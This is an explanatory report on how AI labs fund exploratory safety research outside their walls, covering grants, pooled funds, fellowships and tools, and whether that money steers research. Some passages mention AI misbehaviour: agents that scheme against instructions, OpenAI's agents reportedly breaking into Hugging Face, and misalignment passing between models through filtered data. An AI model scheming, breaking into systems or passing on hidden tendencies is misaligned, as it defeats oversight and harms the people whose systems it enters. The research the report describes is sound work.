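# How AI labs support exploratory safety research outside their walls through university grants, researcher access and open tools

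## Why labs send some safety research outside

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies employ safety researchers, whose work ranges from testing models before release to studying whether a far more capable successor would still do what its makers intended. Between them, the labs also support outside researchers working on the same problems by funding university groups, taking on visiting fellows, giving approved researchers access to their models and releasing free research tools.

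Much of the outside work that labs support is exploratory safety research, which has no fixed deliverable and may take years to pay off, if it ever does. OpenAI's December 2023 call for grant applications, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge to be safe or unsafe to run. One idea it listed for supervising such a model was a lie detector built from the model's internals. A researcher who starts on that may find after two years that it works, that it works only on small models, or that the question made no sense as posed. By contrast, a team building a filter that must block certain requests by launch day can plan the work and tell when it is finished.

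### The competition for compute

Exploratory work needs people and compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Even so, the established labs often complain of being "compute constrained", which Fortune (2026) explained as lacking the data-centre capacity for blue-sky research.

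*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes the next AI model stronger. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. That loss is immediate, while the knowledge gained lowers the danger later. In one version of the economic model, where full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, shifting customers' compute into safety early on lowers the chance to 51 percent. Those figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also has a regulator set the terms of this trade-off, but a research manager with a release due next month has no such regulator, loses the diverted compute now and may never see the benefit.

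The most detailed account of how a lab rations compute is a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, those who worked on something other than large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's newest model beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the following month. He wanted to study models that keep learning from new data, and people close to him said the leadership had refused his requests for computing power and staff.

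Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, because long-term research can still serve the company's main bet, and the complaints came largely from people working on other things. Those complaints were about video, images and continual learning, and hardly any concerned safety. The nearest case is Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research and then joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, but that is a problem with a product already on the market. Applying this report to exploratory safety work is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one.

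Direct figures for safety are rare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how labs allocate compute. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. One week at one company is limited evidence, and the 6 percent includes both urgent and exploratory safety work.

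Urgent safety work also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). A researcher with a five-year question therefore competes for compute with both the next model and safety colleagues whose systems have to run today.

In-house safety teams can lose people as quickly as they lose compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, counted that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months in 2024 (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). This is one person's count from a bad year, but it gives some idea of how fast an in-house programme can shrink.

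### OpenAI's stated case

In February 2026 OpenAI made a grant to The Alignment Project, a pooled fund for independent research that the UK government's AI Security Institute had set up. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, makes an unusually explicit case for sending research outside.

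One reason is division of labour. Labs are in a unique position to do work that depends on frontier models and a great deal of compute, but OpenAI wrote that in many other kinds of inquiry they "do not retain a comparative advantage". In economic terms, a lab's staff might be better than a university's at everything, and it would still make sense to leave the university the work where the lab's lead is smallest, because each hour a lab researcher spends there is an hour not spent on work that only the lab can do. A mathematician who studies computational complexity (how hard a problem is in principle), for example, gains little from a lab's computing power. OpenAI counted conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas among the work where labs lack this advantage, and added that such ideas may not fit neatly with any one organisation's roadmap.

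Outside research is also a kind of insurance. OpenAI conceded that today's dominant methods might not scale as expected, and that a fundamental breakthrough could change the problem. Labs that build on similar methods would then all be wrong at once, and it would help if other researchers had already been working on something unrelated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* raises the same concern, that methods which work on today's models may not work on future ones.

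The insurance argument seems the better of the two. An organisation has trouble hedging against its own roadmap because the people who chose the roadmap would also have to fund the hedge. Tworek's departure is a small example, though not from safety research. His appeals for resources ended in a stand-off with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who, according to people familiar with the dispute, thought the existing architecture was more promising. Pachocki may well have been right, but a company that always backs its best guess ends up with no one working on the alternatives.

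This case for outside research gives no particular reason for a lab, rather than a government or a foundation, to fund it. It also depends on a much sharper line than actually exists between work that needs a frontier model and work that needs only ideas. The lie detector, for example, is highly speculative, but nobody can build one without a capable model to test it on.

### Less flattering explanations

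Recruitment is an obvious reason to fund outside research. In its 2023 call, OpenAI was keen to "bring new people into the field", required no earlier experience in alignment and offered graduate students a one-year fellowship. A young field needs people, and a company that hires from it can also see candidates' work before making them an offer. Career records would help test this motive by showing how many recipients later joined the lab that funded them, and whether the lab favoured students over established professors it had little hope of hiring.

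Labs also have a reputational reason to fund outside research, since a company gains from looking careful whether or not the research makes anything safer. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay on a funder's website, argues that labs have an incentive to prefer solutions that improve their own finances, and that outside researchers may be more comfortable voicing dissent. A funder of independent research has its own stake in that conclusion, but the worry has some support from inside a lab. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI suggesting that the company was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted it, The Irish Times reported. A good test of a lab's motives is whether it pays for work that could embarrass it, and keeps paying after an embarrassing paper comes out. The timing of announcements is weaker evidence, because labs are in the news so often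 that almost any date will fall near some bad press.

A lab might also want cheap labour on questions it has dropped. A few grants would keep it involved in the subject at little risk, and it could read any useful results once they were published. OpenAI's history fits this only loosely, because the company offered its 2023 grants while its own Superalignment project was under way, and the departures that Kokotajlo described came afterwards. Better evidence would be a comparison of a lab's grant topics with the teams it had recently wound down, along with some record of whether the lab ever used the results.

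OpenAI's own explanation can be tested in the same way. If it is right, the money should go to subjects that the lab does not cover itself, and somebody else should choose the projects. The 2026 grant fits this explanation better than the 2023 one. In 2023 OpenAI named the research directions it most wanted, which were those of its own Superalignment project. In 2026 it said that its money would not influence how the fund selects projects.

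We can infer very little about the donors' motives from the size of the gift, because a sum this small is compatible with any motive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments and philanthropies together put a little over £27 million into the fund, about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about eight hours.

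Labs probably have several motives at once, and outsiders will rarely be able to separate them. The motives matter mainly because they help predict when the support might stop. A lab that funds research to recruit will lose interest when it stops hiring, and one that does it for appearances will stop when the funding no longer attracts notice. A lab that funds research as insurance against the main methods failing should increase its support as models become more capable, for as long as doubts about those methods persist.

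### What an outsider can study

How much outside researchers can do depends on which parts of a model they can access. A trained model is made up of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run, alter and inspect it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every word. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the lab's service, which their programs reach through an API, an interface that takes text and returns the model's output.

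Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a closed model ever writes something that it in some sense represents internally as false. Through an API, the researcher could ask the model for the capital of Australia a thousand times, insist in half of the prompts that the capital is Sydney, and count how often the answer changes. That would measure how easily the model's answer can be swayed, but it would not show whether anything inside the model still represented Canberra as the capital.

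With access to activations, the researcher could record them while the model reads statements known to be true or false, train a small program to tell the two sets apart, and use it as a crude lie detector on the answers where the model gave in. Someone who has the weights can also try to defeat the detector, for instance by retraining a copy of the model to lie about geography and checking whether the detector still catches the lies.

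Outsiders can read a closed model's activations or edit its weights only if the lab arranges it. They can do both on open-weight models without the lab's help, but the lab decides which models to open, and a detector that works on Gemma may fail on the larger closed model that people are worried about.

### The arrangements, and what to ask of them

Labs give grants to universities, directly or through pooled funds. In fellowships and residencies, a lab pays or mentors an outside researcher for a fixed term. Access programs give approved researchers free, cheaper or deeper use of a lab's models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-trained tools for reading Gemma's activations. Anthropic helped build an open library for circuit tracing, which follows how the parts of a model influenced one another as it produced an answer. Some tools have a custodian, an outside organisation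 that hosts or maintains them.

Forms of outside support differ in four ways, one of which is who chooses the research question. A lab can choose it openly, by publishing a list of topics, or less visibly, by releasing good tools for one method and none for competing methods.

Research projects differ in which scarce resource they need and who can supply it. A complexity theorist mostly needs a salary, which a government could pay just as well as a lab. Someone building a lie detector for a closed model needs access to the model's internals, which only the lab has.

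Who can stop publication also matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how deep access can limit what outsiders publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise sets out protocols on scope, publication and disclosure periods for the outside assessors the company hosts. Both examples are audits, and a lab has less to fear from a theorist. But any researcher who sees confidential material faces the same pressure, unlike someone working at home on a downloaded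 model.

If a lab withdraws its support, outside researchers can still use any model weights they have downloaded. People who learned the field on the lab's grants keep what they learned, though some of them may by then work for the lab. But researchers lose API access as soon as the lab ends it, and once the lab has retired a closed model, nobody outside can rerun experiments on it.

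## Grants to universities and pooled research funds

A lab that pays for outside research can choose how much control to keep over it. It can write the call for proposals and pick the winners itself, share those jobs with other companies, or pay into a fund that somebody else runs. OpenAI ran the whole process itself for its 2023 grants. That same year the leading labs also started a joint fund, and since 2025 some of them have paid into a pool that the UK government manages.

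### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI opened Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 with $10 million, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university groups, nonprofits and individual researchers. It also offered students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. OpenAI planned to respond to applicants within four weeks of the closing date.

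The call's Superalignment topics included weak-to-strong generalisation, the question of whether a strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor's judgements can outperform that supervisor. Humans would be the weak supervisor of a superhuman model. OpenAI researchers published a paper on the idea that same month. Another topic was scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also wanted work on what happens inside models, on honesty, and on whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer.

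OpenAI's announcement credited several staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team. The advantage of this arrangement is that people who work on a problem every day can quickly tell whether a proposal is any good, and can take a chance on a student whom a university committee would turn down. The drawback is that the programme had no organisation of its own. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI closed the team, and the company does not appear to have held a second round.

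OpenAI has since made grants on other subjects. In August 2026 it funded projects on the economic and social effects of AI, with recipients such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). That call would have been of little use to a professor whose work on model internals began with a Superalignment grant.

The awards already made outlasted the team, at least in part. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared in July 2024, two months after the team closed, and one contributor acknowledged support from both Stanford Data Science and an OpenAI Superalignment grant. Other contributors had funding from British and American public research agencies, Google and the philanthropy Open Philanthropy. The list of funders doesn't show what OpenAI's money paid for. The paper is about technical work that helps people govern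 AI, which is also some way from the topics in the call. Perhaps the grant left its holder free to follow other interests, or it mainly paid for different work.

At least one of the team's research topics found another funder. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and makes grants, supports Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley to use weak-to-strong generalisation to explain the decisions of superhuman systems, for example in chess and Go. A $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy funds FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme. A line of research can therefore continue after the lab team that promoted it is gone, and a lab can shape what outsiders study without paying them, by publishing an interesting idea first.

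### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They and several philanthropic donors also backed the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

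The fund thus lost its outside manager even though no donor had changed its mind. The companies' own association now manages the fund, which is meant partly to support independent evaluations of those companies' models. This won't necessarily corrupt the fund's decisions, but applicants with unwelcome proposals have more reason to worry than before.

The Forum chose 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals and awarded them over $5 million in total, roughly half of the fund's initial money. Only four are universities. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and the California Institute of Technology is building an AI system to detect a class of biological threats. The most open-ended of the four projects is at the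 University of Toronto, which is studying how sanctions might regulate groups of language models that interact with one another.

Most of the other grantees are nonprofits and companies, and they too tend to measure or guard against dangers that the labs already recognise. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors that try to catch an AI agent scheming (secretly working against its instructions) without looking inside the model. This work is worth funding, but little of it is exploratory. The change of manager cannot be the reason for this, because the fund issued its calls while Meridian was still in charge. The Forum intends to go further in the same direction, spending what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks".

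### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Britain. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. The funded projects were in 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

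The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rejected most applicants at the first stage, based on a short form. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed at most 500 words for the problem and approach, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. The first results were scheduled for about a week after the closing date. AISI "research sponsors" judged the forms for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and applicants had to pass on all five.

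Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full applications (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A selection board made the final decisions. The safeguard is sensible, but it applied at a stage when applicants already had a better than even chance of success. AISI's own researchers had far more say over the first cut, which eliminated seven out of eight applicants.

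Even so, the process produced a much more exploratory set of projects than the AI Safety Fund did. Three examples from the UK AI Security Institute give some idea of the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
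- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They want to know, among other things, what changes when a designer can make an agent deliberately forget, which no one can do with a human employee.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. With today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether that makes it possible to steer training towards safer outcomes.

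*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more projects of this kind that Canada's part of the fund supports. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta wants to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to observe. Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto plans to generate artificial data from particle physics. Because the researchers will know exactly what process produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned that process or only a surface pattern.

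A product team at a lab would probably not find time for most of these. Several also need more mathematics than compute, at least at first, which fits OpenAI's argument that labs have no special advantage in theoretical work.

### What a grantee signs

The Alignment Project's terms show how hard it is for a public fund to pay for exploratory research. A proposal needed "clear, tangible outputs" to count as actionable. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly. The money can pay a doctoral student who works on the project but is not meant to cover a four-year doctorate. The four Canadian projects get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

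Universities normally receive the money monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their milestones. If a project cannot be completed, the funders hold a formal review and may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the recipient has valid reasons. A researcher who tests an idea properly and finds that it fails should be safe, since a final report can contain a negative result. A researcher who realises after five months that the original question was badly posed and wants to ask another is in a more awkward position. A lenient sponsor could allow the change, but the terms do not guarantee this.

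The terms on ownership are fairly generous. The recipient owns any intellectual property, and the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it, which it can pass on to others. A company among the backers could therefore in principle use a grantee's invention for free, although the terms don't single out companies. The rules on publication are less settled. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that they should check with their sponsors if they expected to publish. Most academics would want a firmer answer before signing, and the agreement is usually not negotiable.

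The contract is also with the university rather than the researcher, so a researcher who moves to another university mid-project loses the grant. Doctoral students cannot lead an application unless the university employs them. OpenAI's 2023 programme was more open to inexperienced researchers. It had a fellowship for doctoral students and welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment. AISI also welcomed newcomers from other fields, but warned that applicants without evidence of successful research would be less likely to succeed.

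### The second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, however, its *The Alignment Project* said AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

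AISI gave no reason there. Some of the people behind the fund were leaving, which may have been a factor. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to California for family reasons. He founded a nonprofit, Resolution, with researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus and two colleagues from the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project. Resolution aims to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, roughly three to four times the size of the Alignment Project.

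University researchers cannot apply to Resolution for funding instead. Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, plan to do their research in-house and have said only that they may explore passing money on to others in the future. They do not currently plan to hire early-career people who need a lot of mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for that group. The move may well increase total funding for exploratory alignment research, but it leaves young academics with unusual ideas one fewer funder to apply to.

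### If OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The average grant is £450,000, so OpenAI's share corresponds to roughly 12 of the 60 projects. Without OpenAI's money, the fund would still have had over £21 million, well above the £15 million it started with, as well as its staff, reviewers and other donors.

OpenAI described its grant as increasing the number of expert-reviewed proposals the fund could afford in that round. Without the money, the fund would therefore have dropped the dozen proposals nearest the cutoff, which reviewers thought good enough to support but ranked below the rest. Feasibility was one of the criteria, so these may well have included some of the riskier ideas, though that is a guess because the fund has not published its rankings.

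OpenAI withdrawing partway through the grants would be more disruptive, because universities pay salaries first and claim the money afterwards, so they would be left covering the salaries. Whether OpenAI could stop paying then depends on its agreement with Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that helps administer its gift.

The sum also leaves out non-cash support. The fund planned to offer dedicated computing worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), and Amazon Web Services supplies much of it. An economist could work without that computing, but Silverstein and Ganguli need it to test an optimiser at a meaningful scale. If Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all left together, the loss would be well over a fifth, and it would fall mainly on the experimental projects.

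OpenAI was still among the backers when the round failed to open in 2026. A pool protects researchers against the loss of one donor, but it leaves them dependent on the organisation that runs the pool. The same problem arose at the AI Safety Fund when its manager, Meridian, closed, although another manager took over.

### University partnerships, credits and double roles

OpenAI's largest commitment to universities, NextGenAI, mostly funds work other than safety research. The $50 million programme has partners including MIT, Oxford, Duke and Howard University, and is nearly seven times the size of OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. At the University of Michigan, it pays for API credits, computing power and faculty research grants, and sets up a framework for joint projects with OpenAI, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. Those projects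 will focus on applications of AI "that broadly benefit society".

The university's account mentions no share of this reserved for safety. Professors can presumably spend their credits on safety research, and some will, but counting the whole $50 million as safety funding would be wrong. A fair figure would require each university to report which projects it supported.

The form of the support also affects how researchers can use it. Michigan can spend its computing money with any provider, so the experiments it funds do not have to run on OpenAI's models. API credits, by contrast, work only with the company that issued them. Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company, uses credits for a programme specifically about safety. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people doing safety research on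 open-weight models. The company listed some directions it finds promising but deliberately left the list open. Such a grant suits a researcher who already has a salary and needs to run experiments, but it cannot cover a student's living costs for a year while they develop ideas.

Joint research involves a lab more closely in the work than a grant does. The university's researchers may get help from people who know the model well and can run experiments that outsiders cannot. In exchange, the lab's staff help choose the question and see the results early. This seems a good arrangement for studying how to train a better lie detector, but it would be better for someone outside the collaboration to test whether the lab's own lie detector works.

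Some people hold posts at an AI company and at a university or research fund at the same time. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI appointed him to its board of directors in August 2024. He is also one of the expert advisers who guide the direction and research focus of The Alignment Project, as is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Kolter's board seat is a governance role, unlike the common arrangement in which a professor spends part of the week in a company's lab. His advisory role gives an OpenAI director some influence over the direction of a public fund to which OpenAI contributes.

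There is no sign that any of this changed who got a grant. The advisers set the general direction, while the sponsors, the panel and the board dealt with individual applications. The field is so small that a fund which excluded everyone with a link to a lab would have trouble finding competent advisers. The reasonable remedy is for advisers to declare their links and stay out of decisions that involve those links. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review.

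### Whether company money steers research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known critique of industry funding in this area, compares large technology companies with tobacco companies, which spent decades paying for academic research that helped them cast doubt on the harm their products did. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies use similar strategies. By funding universities, a company can look socially responsible, influence the events universities host and the decisions they make, affect what individual scientists choose to study, and find academics receptive to its views.

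A study of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This shows that such ties are common, but not whether they affect research, because a professor may take a company's money and publish what she would have published without it.

Company funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone. A company that funds only academics who already share its outlook changes nobody's mind, but over ten years those academics will have had more students, more compute and more papers than their colleagues, and the field will have moved toward their outlook. A study that asked each professor whether funding had influenced their work would miss this effect, because all of them could honestly answer no.

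The comparison with tobacco annoyed a lot of people. Mohamed Abdalla described the divided response in an interview with Williams (2021), *The paper has been very divisive*. He began to grow disillusioned with Google as an intern there in 2017. That gives him a point of view, as most people who write about this subject have, but it does not affect the count of who took money.

In a broader study, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of the resources that AI research needs. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. This evidence suggests that companies could set the direction of the field without giving universities anything, because they employ most of the researchers and own most of the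 computers.

Both studies cover AI as a whole, where companies usually want better products, so they provide little evidence about safety research in particular. Safety research has a different mix of funders, including a large share from philanthropy, and a lab may want to know about a danger that could ruin it. The closest parallel to tobacco would be a lab that paid for work on problems it expected to solve and avoided work that might show its next model should not be built. Counting who received money cannot detect this, because the count leaves out studies that were never funded.

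The Alignment Project could be used to better test how grants affect research. It gave grants to 60 applicants and shortlisted another 41 research teams that received none. A study could follow both groups for five years and compare what they studied, what they published and how often they criticised the labs. The groups would differ somewhat in quality, so the best comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff. This would measure the effect of money from a mixed pool. To isolate the effect of OpenAI's share, the fund would also have to disclose which projects that share paid for.

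Until somebody does this, we have only OpenAI's assurance that its money does not influence the selection process. This is quite believable for the first round, because AISI published its call in July 2025, before OpenAI had joined, and OpenAI's gift went to proposals that the reviewers had already vetted. But AISI's guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI can decline to use that right, so its assurance may still be true, but it then depends on OpenAI's restraint and not on the fund's rules. If AISI wrote a new call, OpenAI would be involved from the start.

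Rules about selection would not remove every kind of influence. Academics who hope for a lab's money next year may drop a project that would embarrass it this year, and a review panel cannot consider a proposal that was never written. Irving's experience suggests that something similar happens inside labs without anyone ordering it. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He attributes the labs' narrow range of strategies to their natural advantages, their culture and "a dose of groupthink". He and his colleagues at Resolution also chose to stay independent because, if they find that alignment is much harder than hoped, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They had an interest in making this case, since they were raising money for an independent organisation, but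 Irving had worked both inside and outside a lab.

Researchers who want to avoid the labs' money have some alternatives. Schmidt Sciences started a $10 million programme for foundational safety research in 2025 and chose 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). FAR.AI also offers grants, but it lacked the staff to assess open applications and considered only people nominated by established experts. Relying on nominations keeps companies out of the decision but favours researchers who already know those experts.

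These alternatives are also less separate from the labs than they look. Eric Schmidt was OpenAI's partner in the 2023 grants, and Schmidt Sciences, which he co-founded, has backed both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. FAR.AI is one of the 11 grantees of the companies' fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, about as much as the entire Alignment Project. Redwood has since investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which is work that a lab might prefer not to fund. But according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of this philanthropic money, some $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A fall in the labs' value could therefore also shrink their critics' budgets.

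## Fellowships and residencies for outside researchers

Researchers on grants usually stay at their own institutions and work on questions they proposed. Fellowships and residencies usually last only a few months, and the lab supplies a mentor and often the research question. The best-documented example is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025.

### From application to paper

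Anthropic announced the programme in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The company's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and it wanted to help more engineers and scientists move into safety from other fields. Anthropic hoped each fellow would finish the six months as first or joint first author of a paper.

Constellation, an organisation that runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, handles the applications. Candidates provide references, complete technical assessments and interviews, and finally discuss research. They must program fluently in Python and already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. They do not need a PhD, a publication or machine learning experience, which makes the programme more open to beginners than the Alignment Project.

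Anthropic's mentors then pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and works out the details with the mentor. One possible mentor is Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In the pilot, fellows had weekly research meetings and could talk to their mentors on Slack in between.

Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for compute. Fellows mostly work with open-weight models and public APIs, so they usually have no more access to Claude, Anthropic's model, than a paying customer does. This prevents them from studying some questions about what happens inside Claude, but it makes their experiments easier for others to repeat and should leave Anthropic little confidential material to redact from their papers. Fellows are expected to produce something public by the end of the term, such as a paper submission. Some then get an extension or a job offer.

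Anthropic has since cut the term to four months and now runs several cohorts a year. The programme has also expanded beyond safety, and by June 2026 it had five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), and economics, society and policy (Rumage, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 2026). The latest cohort starts in January 2027 with the same five tracks (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). A fellow on the systems track might speed up a safety tool or make any model cheaper to train, so the number of fellows is no longer a count of safety researchers.

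### What a fellow costs

In its job advertisement for cohorts from July 2026, Anthropic offers a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months. Compute adds $60,000, so one fellow costs roughly $125,000, not counting benefits, the workspace, Constellation's work and the mentor's time. The mentor's time may be the hardest of these for another funder to replace, because a foundation cannot assign a lab's researchers to supervise fellows.

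Fellows in the pilot received $2,100 a week, and Anthropic budgeted about $10,000 a month for each fellow's research costs. Over six months that came to about $115,000 per fellow, including $60,000 for research. Each fellow's research budget is still $60,000, but fellows now have four months to spend it instead of six. This suits people who need to run many experiments quickly better than people who need time to think.

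The average Alignment Project grant would pay for nearly five Anthropic fellowships. At the current rate, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, or roughly two-thirds of the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic has thus become a substantial funder of outside researchers, although some of its fellowship money now goes to work other than safety.

### Subliminal learning and other results

Anthropic regularly cites a result called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. The fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked on it with several colleagues. Their mentors included Samuel Marks at Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works outside the company.

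The experiment starts with a "teacher" model that has a harmless quirk, such as a love of owls. The teacher generates sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the "student", on the remaining sequences. Although the student was fine-tuned only on numbers, it shows the teacher's preference when the researchers ask about its favourite animal. Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering, and that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

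This matters because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If the model that wrote the text had a dangerous tendency, a developer who checked the text for dangerous content might find nothing wrong and still pass the tendency on to the new model.

Later work suggests the effect is less robust than this makes it sound. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the University of Chicago, mainly on two small open-weight models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" of that addition limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transmission at intermediate ranks and none when they retrained all of the model's weights.

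Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one test, before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about its favourite animal. After it was fine-tuned on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, at the best rank for that test, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals than Cloud, Le and their colleagues had, so it is real, but it looks like an unreliable way for one model to influence another.

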